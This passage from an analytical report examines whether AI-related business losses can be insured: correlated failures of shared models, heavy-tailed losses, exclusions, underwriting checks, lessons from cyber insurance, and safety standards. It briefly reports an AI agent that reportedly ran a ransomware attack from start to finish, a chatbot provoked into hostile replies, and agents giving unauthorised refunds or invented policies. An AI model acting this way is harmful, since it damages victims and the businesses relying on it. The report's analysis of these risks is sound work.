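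Attackers can also cause correlated losses at companies that share no supplier. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it believes is the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. According to Artzt and deVadoss in *Agentic AI and the law*, the agent combined more than 600 actions and got in through passwords that nobody had changed and a flaw that already had a fix. Thousands of companies have weaknesses like these, and an attacker could run copies of the agent against all of them for little more than the cost of computing.

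Agents may also cause losses by reacting to one another. Suppose many retailers' purchasing agents treat falling stocks of a product as the start of a shortage and order early. Their orders would then create the shortage, even if each agent ran on a different model and followed its instructions correctly. Trout and colleagues give a small real example from 2023, when people posted hostile replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made it easier to provoke into more of them. No such feedback loop has yet caused a catastrophic loss.

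A court ruling can make a practice more expensive for every company that uses it. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this kind of "legal shock" as one of five ways that AI losses could accumulate, and Hinton (2026) draws attention to it in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. If an appeals court ruled that companies are fully liable for their chatbots' financial advice, every company with such a chatbot would immediately become riskier to insure. Some liability policies cover harm that occurred during the policy year even if the claim arrives much later, so a ruling in 2029 could also produce claims on policies from 2026. Unexpected changes in liability law contributed to the near collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

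Some features of the market reduce these risks. Each provider offers several kinds of model that fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Developers also fix flaws quickly. But a backup helps only when somebody knows that the main model has failed. A company will switch within minutes if the model stops answering, but it may take weeks to notice and switch if the model gives plausible wrong answers.

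### Why selling more policies stops helping

Let *s* be the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, *n* the number of policies, and *r* the correlation between the losses on any two of them. *r* is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always move together. The standard deviation of the average loss is:

*s* × √((1 − *r*)/*n* + *r*)

The formula comes from adding up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The *n* policies' own variances add up to *n* × *s*², and the correlation between each pair of policies adds *n*(*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average. The number of pairs grows with the square of *n*, so with enough policies, even a small correlation adds more to the total than the policies' own variances do.

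| Number of policies | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.10*s* | 0.14*s* | 0.24*s* |
| 10,000 | 0.01*s* | 0.10*s* | 0.22*s* |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001*s* | 0.10*s* | 0.22*s* |

If the correlation between losses is 0.05, the standard deviation of the average loss on 10,000 policies is about 22 times what it would be if the losses were independent. Selling another 990,000 policies makes almost no difference, because the standard deviation can't fall below *s* × √*r*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy and *r* is the correlation.

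Even a small correlation between companies' claims, such as 0.05, can leave an insurer with disastrous losses in a single year. Suppose 10,000 companies all use one model, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing $50,000, like the shops in the first section. The correlation would be 0.05 if 1.7% of them claimed in 99 years out of 100, and 33% claimed in the year when the model failed badly. The insurer would pay about $8 million in an ordinary year and $166 million in the bad one.

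To survive the bad year, the insurer needs about $16,600 per policy in premiums and reserves, compared with $1,150 when losses are independent. If investors want a return of 8% a year on the extra money, the insurer has to add about $1,200 to each premium, which is more than the expected loss of $1,000. Signing up another 10,000 users of the same model would double the claims in the bad year and leave the cost per policy unchanged.

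An insurer can reduce the amount it needs per policy by finding customers who use other models. If 55% of the companies used the failing model, matching Anthropic's share in Menlo Ventures' figures, the insurer would need about $9,500 per policy. If the customers were split evenly between three models that never fail together, it would need about $6,100, but it would have bad years three times as often.

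Leung and colleagues apply their six insurability criteria to the failure of a shared foundation model and conclude that it violates three: losses aren't independent, the maximum loss has no bound, and no customer would pay a premium that covered the worst case. They are right that losses aren't independent. But their claim about the maximum loss is inconsistent with how they treat hallucination, where they count losses as bounded because the contract caps them. The same caps apply here, so the insurer above can't lose more than 10,000 × $50,000, or $500 million.

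Whether customers would pay depends on how many of them the failure hits. In the example, it hits a third of them and the charge for capital roughly doubles the price, which some companies would accept. If the failure hit every customer, the charge would rise to about $3,900 on an expected loss of roughly $1,000, and the insurer would probably find few buyers.

### When the largest losses dominate

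The formula above works only if a policy's loss has a finite standard deviation. Some losses have tails so heavy that they have no finite standard deviation. A distribution has a heavy tail when extremely large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

In a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is proportional to 1 ÷ *x*ᵅ. If α is 3, a loss ten times as large is 1,000 times as rare, but if α is 1, it is only ten times as rare. When α is 1, losses between $10 million and $100 million add as much to the average as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and each tenfold range above that adds the same amount again. The average is therefore infinite unless something caps the losses.

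Pooling works less well as α falls. In one family of heavy-tailed distributions, called stable distributions, the spread of the average of *n* independent losses is proportional to *n* raised to the power (1/α − 1):

| α | Spread of the average of 100 losses, compared with a single loss |
| --- | --- |
| 2 (the bell curve) | 0.1 times |
| 1.5 | 0.22 times |
| 1 | The same |
| 0.5 | 100 times |

At α = 1, an insurer's average loss across 100 policies is as unpredictable as its loss on a single policy. Below that, each new policy makes the average less predictable, because it adds another chance of a loss that dwarfs all the others.

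*Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) uses this idea to explain why insurers may refuse a risk that they could cover together. It assumes that losses have heavy tails and that an insurer can lose no more than its own capital. If losses also have a maximum, a large enough pool reduces the risk. But a small pool can be worse than none, so an insurer gains nothing by sharing the risk with one or two others. All the insurers might be better off in one large pool, yet none wants to enter before the rest. Someone, such as an industry body or a government, has to bring them in together.

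AI losses may not behave like this. Nobody has enough AI claims to estimate α, and pooling still works for values above 1, though more slowly. An individual insurer can avoid the problem with a policy limit. If no policy can pay more than $5 million, the standard deviation of one policy's loss is at most $2.5 million, and pooling independent policies works again. Customers then bear any losses above the limit. The limit also doesn't control how many customers claim after a single failure, which could be ten or 10,000.

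### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike cost

The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, and the data company PCS put insurers' share at about $3 billion. Most of the insured loss fell under property policies, which helps explain why cyber insurers' claims stayed low that year. The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, lost in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023 and then settled.

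Property insurers could afford the losses from NotPetya because they hold enough capital to cover natural disasters. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria cost them about $90 billion in the same year.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The risk modeler CyberCube estimated that insurers lost up to $1.5 billion, according to a headline linked in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026). Another modeler, Parametrix, estimated that the largest American companies had direct losses of $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that.

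Insurers avoided most of the cost because of their policy terms and because CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Cyber policies usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours, and large companies have high deductibles. Even $1.5 billion is only about a tenth of the world's annual cyber premiums, which Uddagiri puts at close to $15 billion for 2025.

An insurer's survival depends on the size of its total losses relative to its capital, whether they come from one customer or a thousand. *The coverage gap* reports a common claim about AI from Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company but could not price a failure in a widely used model. Yet insurers absorbed the CrowdStrike outage, a correlated loss about three times that size, without much trouble.

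A shared AI model could still do more damage than CrowdStrike's update. People notice a crashed computer right away, and the loss stops growing once it restarts. If a model update introduced an error into tax calculations, thousands of accountants might file wrong returns for weeks before anyone noticed. Waiting periods wouldn't reduce the insurers' losses, because they apply to lost hours of work, and clients would be suing over the wrong returns.

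### Scenarios without loss figures

Modelers simulate thousands of hurricanes and calculate what each would cost an insurer's policyholders. They have done something similar for cloud outages. In *Cloud Down* (2018), Lloyd's and the modeler AIR assumed that a leading cloud provider went offline in the United States for three to six days. They estimated losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

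Insurers do not yet seem to have an equivalent for AI models. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues were still urging modelers to begin work on AI catastrophe scenarios. They want each scenario to define the event, estimate the largest probable loss, and give the loss an insurer should expect once in 100 or 250 years. Their example of a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage illustrates how a disaster could spread through the economy and is not the result of a model.

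CyberCube's September 2026 study lists several events that could affect many companies, including an outage at Anthropic, a flawed model version and a poisoned data source. It includes a grid of six families of AI losses and eleven types of policy, but, as Hinton notes, every square is left blank for insurers to fill in. The grid should help an insurer find the policies that might pay, but the insurer can't use it to work out how much capital to hold.

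The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body for the Lloyd's market, surveyed its members in mid-2025 about a range of AI losses because it had no credible claims data (*Understanding AI Exposures*, 2026). The scenarios included a self-driving car that injures its driver, a water system that makes people ill, and a failed airport system that delays flights. Respondents saw considerable potential for losses in professional services, but rated the product recall scenario "minimal" and the accident and health scenario "low". These ratings measure concern, and most of the examples involve a single accident rather than one model failing for many customers at once.

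A regulator could make insurers find out which of their customers use a particular AI model by running a stress test based on a faulty update to that model. The UK's insurance regulator scheduled a live stress test for May 2026, and *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST*, by Lister, Lawrence and Ali, names a cloud outage among the events the regulator might choose.

An insurer can do a rough version itself. Suppose it has 2,000 business customers with policy limits of $5 million, and 1,000 of them use the same model. A faulty update causes a $2 million loss at some of those companies:

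| Share of the model's users that suffer a loss | Claims | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | $200 million |
| 40% | 400 | $800 million |
| 80% | 800 | $1.6 billion |

All these figures are invented, and a real insurer would also have to guess the first column. The exercise is still worth doing, because an insurer with $300 million of capital would learn that it could go bankrupt if the update harmed as few as one in six of the model's users.

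### Sub-limits and the meaning of one event

The simplest protection is a sub-limit. If each policy in the example paid no more than $250,000 for failures of an outside AI model, 400 claims would cost the insurer $100 million instead of $800 million. The customers would bear the other $700 million. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a paper by the insurance economist Martin Eling that recommends narrow cover and conservative limits.

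Insurers also use aggregation clauses, which treat related losses as a single event. Suppose the retailer's policy pays up to $1 million per event after a $50,000 deductible, and its agent costs each of 40 business customers $100,000. If the losses count as one event, the insurer pays the $1 million limit. If they count as 40, it pays $50,000 for each, or $2 million. If each loss were below the deductible, as in the Air Canada example, the retailer would want them to count as one event.

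How much an insurer can recover from its reinsurer depends on the same question. Suppose the insurer with 400 claims of $250,000 has a reinsurance contract that pays everything above $10 million for a single event. If the faulty update counts as one event, the insurer pays $10 million and the reinsurer pays $90 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, the insurer pays all $100 million, because no single loss exceeds $10 million.

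Courts have struggled with such clauses even when the facts were clear. After September 2001, insurers and the leaseholder of the World Trade Center fought over whether two planes hitting two towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Judges often look at how close together the losses were in time and place. Trout and colleagues think these tests work poorly for digital losses, since a faulty model might cause harm in 40 countries over three weeks. They suggest that policies specify when losses count as one, for instance whether similar false statements that stem from one bad dataset do.

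An insurer could define all losses from the same version of a model as one event. The insurer and policyholder could still disagree about whether a model is the same version after the provider fixes part of the fault.

### Excluding failures at the model provider

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at the foundation model provider, including outages, defects and hallucinations. The exclusion removes the claims most likely to arrive together and lets insurers offer higher limits for everything else, but it also removes the cover customers can least replace. The retailer can improve its own instructions but can't repair the provider's model, and the provider's contract usually limits compensation to a year's fees.

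The exclusion is hard to apply when a failure has several possible causes. Suppose the retailer's agent starts giving refunds to people who never bought anything. The provider updated the model on Monday. On Tuesday an employee rewrote the agent's instructions, and on Wednesday somebody added an outdated refund policy to the documents it consults. The insurer will blame Monday's update, because the exclusion would then apply, and the retailer will blame its own changes. American courts generally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so without records showing which change caused the failure, the insurer may have to pay for a failure it meant to exclude.

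To find the cause, an investigator needs a log of each conversation that shows the model version, the retailer's instructions, the documents the agent read, the filter settings, and every action the agent took. The investigator can then rerun the conversation, changing one thing at a time. If the agent refuses the refunds when the old model runs with the new instructions, the update is probably to blame. If it refuses them when the new model runs with the old instructions, the retailer's changes are probably to blame. The agent might refuse them in both tests because the failure needed both changes, in which case the policy has to specify who pays.

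Replaying conversations has limits. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, or changed it without changing its name. Models also give different answers to the same message, so the investigator has to run each conversation many times. Suppose the old model makes wrong refunds in 1% of a set of conversations and the new one in 4%. The update then accounts for about three-quarters of the new model's errors, but the investigator can't tell which ones. It would be more sensible for an insurer and its customer to agree beforehand to split the loss in that proportion than to argue over every refund.

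Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that some policies avoid part of the problem by covering only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The insurer then knows how many of its customers depend on each model. But if the provider replaces the model automatically, a retailer could lose its cover without having done anything.

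Outages are much easier to exclude than wrong answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish records of when their services were down, so an insurer and a customer rarely need to argue about the cause. An insurer could exclude long outages and cover wrong answers up to a sub-limit, whoever was at fault. It would pay for some errors that the provider caused, but it would know its maximum loss and save the cost of proving where each error began.

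## Can insurers identify better safeguards, and do they charge less for them?

Exclusions and sub-limits apply equally to careful and careless customers. Insurance can make AI systems safer only if insurers can tell these customers apart and offer the careful ones better terms. CSIS regards the difficulty of telling them apart as the most basic obstacle to AI insurance, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls they claim to have exist. Much of the useful evidence comes from cyber insurers, who have worked on the same problem for more than 20 years.

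### What an underwriter can check

The cheapest check is a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent deals with customers, whether it takes actions or only recommends them, and who in the company is responsible for it. They think the answers about people may be among the most informative. For example, a manager who doesn't know the rule of two, the limit on an agent's abilities described earlier, probably hasn't applied it.

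But customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and underwriters may be too trusting. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

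An auditor can check the answers against access settings, incident logs and records of past tests. Trout and colleagues recommend two audits, with time in between for the customer to fix any problems the auditor found. A customer that doesn't fix the problems would pay more or lose its cover at renewal.

Testers can also examine the system itself. Besides performance evaluations and red teaming, Trout and colleagues recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately break one part of a system to see whether the rest can handle the failure. At the retailer, they might make the stock-counting agent report that every shelf is empty and watch whether the purchasing agent orders far too many coats. Outsiders can find differences between systems by testing them. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models, the results varied widely, although the models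 were about equally capable. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the variation to safeguards.

Model providers could continuously send insurers data on each agent, including its model version, its filter setting, which tools it uses, how often it asks a person for approval, and whether its conversations are drifting from, say, deliveries into financial advice. Cyber insurers already get similar data from cloud providers, and this lets them sell small policies profitably.

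Frequent checks matter because a customer can change its safeguards after buying the policy. In the earlier filter example, the retailer's harmful failures cost $400,000 a year with the filter set at 0.9 and $2 million a year without it. If the retailer switches the filter off at a random moment between checks, the insurer's delay in noticing has the following cost:

| How the insurer checks | Average delay | Extra losses before it notices |
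| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audit | 6 months | $800,000 |
| Quarterly test | 6 to 7 weeks | $200,000 |
| Daily data from the model provider | Half a day | $2,200 |

### Three standards and one invented answer

An underwriter can save work by relying on a standard, a published list of practices that an auditor can check. To see how AI standards differ, suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a coat when the limit is 30.

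Trout and colleagues compare how several standards deal with invented answers like this one. ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which is unrelated to the Insurance Services Office. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, a US government agency, and AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | AIUC-1 |
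| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented answers | Not mentioned. The company must define and document how it checks its system | Named as a risk, with recommended ways to measure and reduce them | Specific safeguards required, such as a filter that compares answers with source documents |
| Required test scores | None | None | Yes, in tests repeated every quarter |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Revisions | Probably every five years | Every few years | Every quarter |

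The retailer could meet ISO 42001's checking requirement with a well-documented procedure that misses most invented answers. It could ignore the NIST framework's recommendations, which are voluntary. Only AIUC-1 would require the agent to pass a test, so on paper it is the most useful of the three to an underwriter. It is also the most burdensome for the customer, and its requirements keep changing.

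However, AIUC both writes this standard and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. Trout and two coauthors disclose that they work there and say they used only the standards' published texts. AIUC gains customers when more companies pass, so the insurers that supply its capital have good reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate. Trout and colleagues expect early audits to reveal which controls reduce losses, which implies that nobody can yet show that certified companies have fewer claims.

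A standard can also affect court cases. When American judges decide whether a company took reasonable care, they rarely refer to ISO's older cybersecurity standard but often refer to NIST's free one. Trout and colleagues expect the same pattern with AI standards. A certificate will almost never settle a negligence case, but the records a company kept to earn it can help in its defense. A liability insurer may therefore value a standard that produces good records, even if it does not stop an AI agent from giving customers false return policies.

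### The warning from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and charge less to companies that used them, spreading good security much as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. The market grew, but in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that it did little to improve security. They expect the same of AI insurance.

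Cyber insurers began with poor data, since most companies had no duty to report attacks and good reason to hide them. The data they did collect went out of date as attackers changed their methods. The surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled some customers' premiums.

Insurers also relied on questionnaires that missed important weaknesses. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because insurers couldn't measure security well, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid the same premium as before.

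*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds two reasons why the problem persisted. Brokers and customers preferred insurers who asked few questions, so an insurer that demanded a thorough inspection risked losing business. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims might use the record in a lawsuit. Insurers therefore lost the information they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

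For most AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff want laws that require companies to report harm and test their systems, without waiting for insurers to demand it. They make exceptions for driverless cars and narrow performance guarantees.

### What the price lists contain

American insurers file many of their pricing rules with state regulators, so researchers can check how much security affects the price. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues collected more than 180 filings from 2007 to 2017, including 96 rate schedules, for *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*.

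The simplest schedules charged every customer the same. One was based on a 0.2% chance of a computer attack each year and a cost of $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. With 35% of the premium set aside for profit, the price was $153. Others set a basic premium according to the customer's size. In one, it rose from $5,000 for a company with up to $100 million in assets to $45,000 for one with $75 billion to $100 billion. Insurers then adjusted the premium for industry, for example multiplying it by 0.85 for an accounting firm and 1.20 for a hospital.

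Some insurers said in their filings that they had analyzed competitors' rates to set their own, which Romanosky and colleagues describe as "using someone else's guess".

Other insurers charged more for weak security. One in California multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if the customer had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if the customer did neither. A $5,000 premium could therefore fall to $4,000 or rise to $6,000. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier (2017), *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, only the more sophisticated policies took security into account.

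These filings largely support Schwarcz and Wolff, although it is safer to say that most premiums ignore security than that all do. The Californian example also shows how weak a security discount can be. It rewards a company for having a document, which can be well written and reviewed every year even if the company's servers are unprotected.

The sample ends in 2017, before the ransomware surge led insurers to demand more of applicants. Insurers may still be asking the wrong questions, though. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice* found that application forms leave out many recommended controls, especially those for management and for responding to an attack.

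### Which controls predict fewer claims?

To find out which questions are worth asking, the broker Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched customers' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, it divided the chance of an incident among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

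An insurer that wants to give discounts also needs to know how many customers already have the control. The last column below is calculated from Marsh's figures:

| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it | Incident rate of those companies, compared with the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software that keeps every computer on secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% lower |
| Tight management of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% lower |
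| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% lower |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 47% lower |

Secure settings have by far the highest ratio but would justify only a small discount, because almost every company has them. An insurer would do better to require them and turn away the 4% of companies that don't. The high ratio also depends on the few companies without secure settings. Quick patching and tight limits on administrator rights are better candidates for a discount, because only a minority of companies have them and those companies are safer.

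Multi-factor authentication, one of the three controls that insurers asked about most, was less effective than expected. Companies that required it for remote access, administrators and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. On two of the three separate questions about these uses, companies that answered "yes" had slightly more incidents than those that answered "no". This is consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about questionnaires, since partial use earned a "yes" but provided little protection.

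Marsh looked at each control separately, so a control's ratio may reflect other things that well-run companies do. Fixing critical flaws within a week had a ratio of 1.57, lower than the ratio for fixing less serious flaws that quickly. If the fixes themselves explained the results, fixing critical flaws should have the higher ratio. More likely, companies that fix even less serious flaws within a week are careful in general.

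Marsh McLennan's follow-up, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), similarly reports that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Rehearsals mostly help after an attack has succeeded, but Marsh suggests that planning also encourages better security habits in general.

This distinction affects what a discount can achieve. An insurer can reasonably charge quick fixers less even if their speed is only a sign of good management. But in that case, a badly run company that starts fixing flaws quickly just to get the discount may see little drop in its claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) gives some evidence that quick fixes themselves help. It reviewed studies of security controls and found that reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers consistently worked best, followed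 by prompt fixes. Researchers with ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, which sells help with such problems, wrote the review.

No comparable study of AI safeguards appears to exist. An insurer would need roughly 1,100 customers with a safeguard and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4% to 2% in the share who make a claim each year. By the time the insurer had the results, many of those customers would have replaced their models.

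### Conditions of cover and the price of using AI

Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff's conclusion in December 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI republished the reply as *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout worked for AIUC by then but had done the research before joining. Trout agrees that moral hazard is a danger, but argues that insurers can more than offset it when companies were taking too little care before they were insured. For example, a company racing to market may neglect safety, and it has little reason to pay for safety research that also helps its competitors.

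By the same logic, insurance has less to correct when customers already punish mistakes. Trout, in the earlier paper on regulation by insurance, finds that such regulation has less potential when risks are small or when products harm their own buyers. A retailer whose agent gives wrong answers will lose shoppers whether or not it has insurance, so its insurer may add little.

In reply, Trout also points out that an insurer doesn't need an accurate price to require a safeguard. Cyber insurers now commonly refuse customers without multi-factor authentication, and many scan customers' systems for weaknesses all year instead of relying on an annual form. The Geneva Association also says insurers set minimum security standards and send customers alerts. But outside scans are less useful for AI because they can't show what a company uses its model for.

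Competition can also weaken such conditions. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could have limited the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 by requiring multi-factor authentication sooner. They blame the soft market of the time, in which insurers were competing too hard for customers to be strict. They want reinsurers and regulators to impose minimum requirements on everyone, which comes close to conceding Schwarcz and Wolff's point about brokers.

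Trout also argues that premiums could slow the race among AI companies, because each expansion would cost more to insure. Even if premiums don't depend on safeguards, they can rise with the amount of risky activity, in this case how much a company uses AI. Similarly, a trucking company that pays for insurance by the mile has a reason to drive fewer miles, however badly its drivers behave.

The effect depends on how much the insurance costs compared with the activity. The retailer's premium of $28,600 for 10 million conversations works out at about 0.3 cents each, and the cautious premium of $311,400 at about 3 cents. A conversation with an employee costs the retailer $4, so it wouldn't use the agent less at either price. The effect could be much larger for a company training a powerful new model, if its insurance covered the worst possible accident.

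Premiums also have to vary with the insured's use of AI, and premiums based on revenue don't. Pricing this crude neither discourages risky activity nor rewards care.

### Do low loss ratios show that insurers prevent losses?

An insurer's loss ratio is its claims divided by its premiums. Trout and colleagues compared the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. On average, the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios was 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. Trout and colleagues conclude that disciplined insurers select better customers and help them avoid losses.

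Part of this result is true by definition, because Trout and colleagues sorted the insurers by loss ratio and the lowest quarter had to be below average. Luck could also produce a large gap. If 20 equally good insurers had loss ratios that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the best five would beat the worst five by about 53 points in a typical year. It is hard to say whether luck plays so large a part, but a few big ransomware claims can sharply raise one insurer's loss ratio in a year when another insurer has none.

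Even if the same insurers do well every year, a low loss ratio can come about in several ways. Take an insurer with $100 million in premiums and $60 million in claims, which is a loss ratio of 60%. It could reach 40% by any of these methods:

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Losses suffered by all its original customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charges everyone 50% more | $150 million | $60 million | 40% | $60 million |
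| Drops its riskiest customers | $80 million | $32 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Gets customers to improve their security | $100 million | $40 million | 40% | $40 million |

The dropped customers still suffer $28 million of losses, with another insurer or with none. Only better security reduces the harm.

The widening gap in 2020 suggests that some insurers had been more careful than others, but choosing safer customers would explain it as well as preventing losses would. Trout and colleagues also mention Corvus and Beazley, which report low loss ratios and help customers with their security. These insurers also choose their customers, so selection could explain their low loss ratios too.

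Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses, reported by the insurer Allianz, in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% in four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is probably the best evidence here that insurers prevent some attacks, but companies that buy cyber insurance may be more careful anyway, and insurers turn away the least secure. An insurer could run a more convincing test by offering free security help to a random half of its customers and comparing the number of claims from each half.

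Insurance may attract some attacks, because criminals who know that a victim has ransomware cover can expect an insurer to help pay. A full account of insurance's effects would have to include the harm from these attacks.

### How large are the discounts?

Cyber insurers take up to 25% off the premium for excellent security, according to Trout and colleagues. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40%, depending on what their engineers found at each plant. Trout and colleagues urge AI insurers to offer discounts of a similar size but give no example of an insurer that has published one.

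Even a real discount can be too small to change what a company does. In the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied, a typical cyber premium was $10,000 to $25,000. A 25% discount would save $2,500 to $6,250 a year, which wouldn't pay for much of a security engineer's time. A nuclear plant pays far more for insurance, so a 40% discount is worth having, although plants must also satisfy a government regulator that can shut them down.

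The AI retailer is more like the cyber customer. If a new safeguard halved its harmful failures, its fair premium would fall from $28,600 to $14,300. An insurer that capped discounts at 25% would pass on only half of that saving, or $7,150. The retailer would probably buy a $5,000 safeguard for that discount, but not a $50,000 one.

Refusing cover is a stronger incentive than a lower premium. If a large customer won't sign a $2 million contract with the retailer's software supplier unless the supplier is insured, the supplier will work hard to satisfy an underwriter. AIUC and others sell AI insurance this way today, but it works only while customers care about the certificate.

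### Underwriters Laboratories and electrical fires

Insurers faced a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. Faulty wiring and appliances were starting fires, and property insurers had no long record to guide them. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. No law required the UL mark, but insurers and shops came to expect it. Courts and electrical codes later began to refer to UL's standards. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers also founded, wrote many of those codes.

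Insurers paid for this work when each manufacturer had little reason to do it alone. The work was also in insurers' interest, because an insurer that covers a whole street benefits when any house on it is less likely to burn. This part of the history supports the proposal by Trout and colleagues that insurers pay for AI standards in the same way.

They also give the modern example of a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL published a standard for the device in 1996, and the national electrical code adopted it in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. American home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

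That is a fall of 27%, but the device can explain only part of it. The code mainly affected new homes, and only about a fifth of American homes in 2019 were built in 2000 or later. If the device halved electrical fires in those homes, the national total would have fallen by about 10%. Newer wiring, safer appliances and other changes must account for the rest. By 1996 UL had long since stopped depending on insurers for money, so the example is better evidence for the value of standards than for the value of insurance.

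Fire insurers also used prices. The Insurance Services Office scores American towns from 0 to 105.5 on their fire engines, training, water supply and emergency call handling, and property owners in towns with good scores pay less for insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents. But an agent's score would go out of date much faster than a town's.

### What insurers learned from anesthesia claims

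The anesthesia project described earlier is a better example of insurers finding out which safeguards work, because the pooled claims contained patterns that no single hospital could have seen.

Premiums provide further evidence beyond the tenfold fall in deaths. According to Trout and colleagues, anesthesiologists' premiums fell both in dollars and relative to other doctors' premiums, even though the average payment per successful claim rose. The frequency of claims therefore probably fell, and by more than in other specialties.

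But the project doesn't deserve credit for the whole improvement. Some of the fall in deaths came before it began collecting claims in the mid-1980s. In the same decade, hospitals bought devices that continuously measure patients' blood oxygen, and the profession adopted its first national monitoring standards. New drugs and better training helped too. The claims gave hospitals evidence that better monitoring could save patients, so the project's effect is hard to separate from that of the new devices.

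The share of claims involving death or brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, but this is weaker evidence than the death rate. The share would have fallen just as much if such claims had stayed at 56 a year while all others rose from 44 to 119, and no one would have been saved.

AI insurers could copy the most important part of the anesthesia project, which was sharing claims. Cyber insurers didn't form a company to do this, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues think sharing should be easier with AI, because a statistic such as how often a model invents answers doesn't expose anyone's personal data or help an attacker. But the anesthesia researchers had confidential files to work from. Lawyers may give an AI company that expects a lawsuit the same advice they gave victims of cyberattacks, and the company may then keep no record of which safeguards failed.

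## Can catastrophic AI losses be insured?

Private insurers could probably cover an AI accident that costs a few hundred million dollars, at a high price. They might cover one that costs several billion if governments pressured them to. Beyond about $20 billion, victims would depend on the developer's own money or on a government, and nobody could compensate for human extinction.

Insurers usually call a loss catastrophic once it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars. In discussions of AI policy, the word often means something much worse, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help or the collapse of a power grid. Trout and colleagues call these societal-scale risks. Ordinary business insurance wouldn't pay for most of them. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

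### How much could private insurers pay?

| Size of the loss | Who might cover it | Basis for the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $50 million | Specialist AI insurers | The largest limits on sale |
| A few hundred million dollars | A few large specialty insurers | Trout's conversations with insurers |
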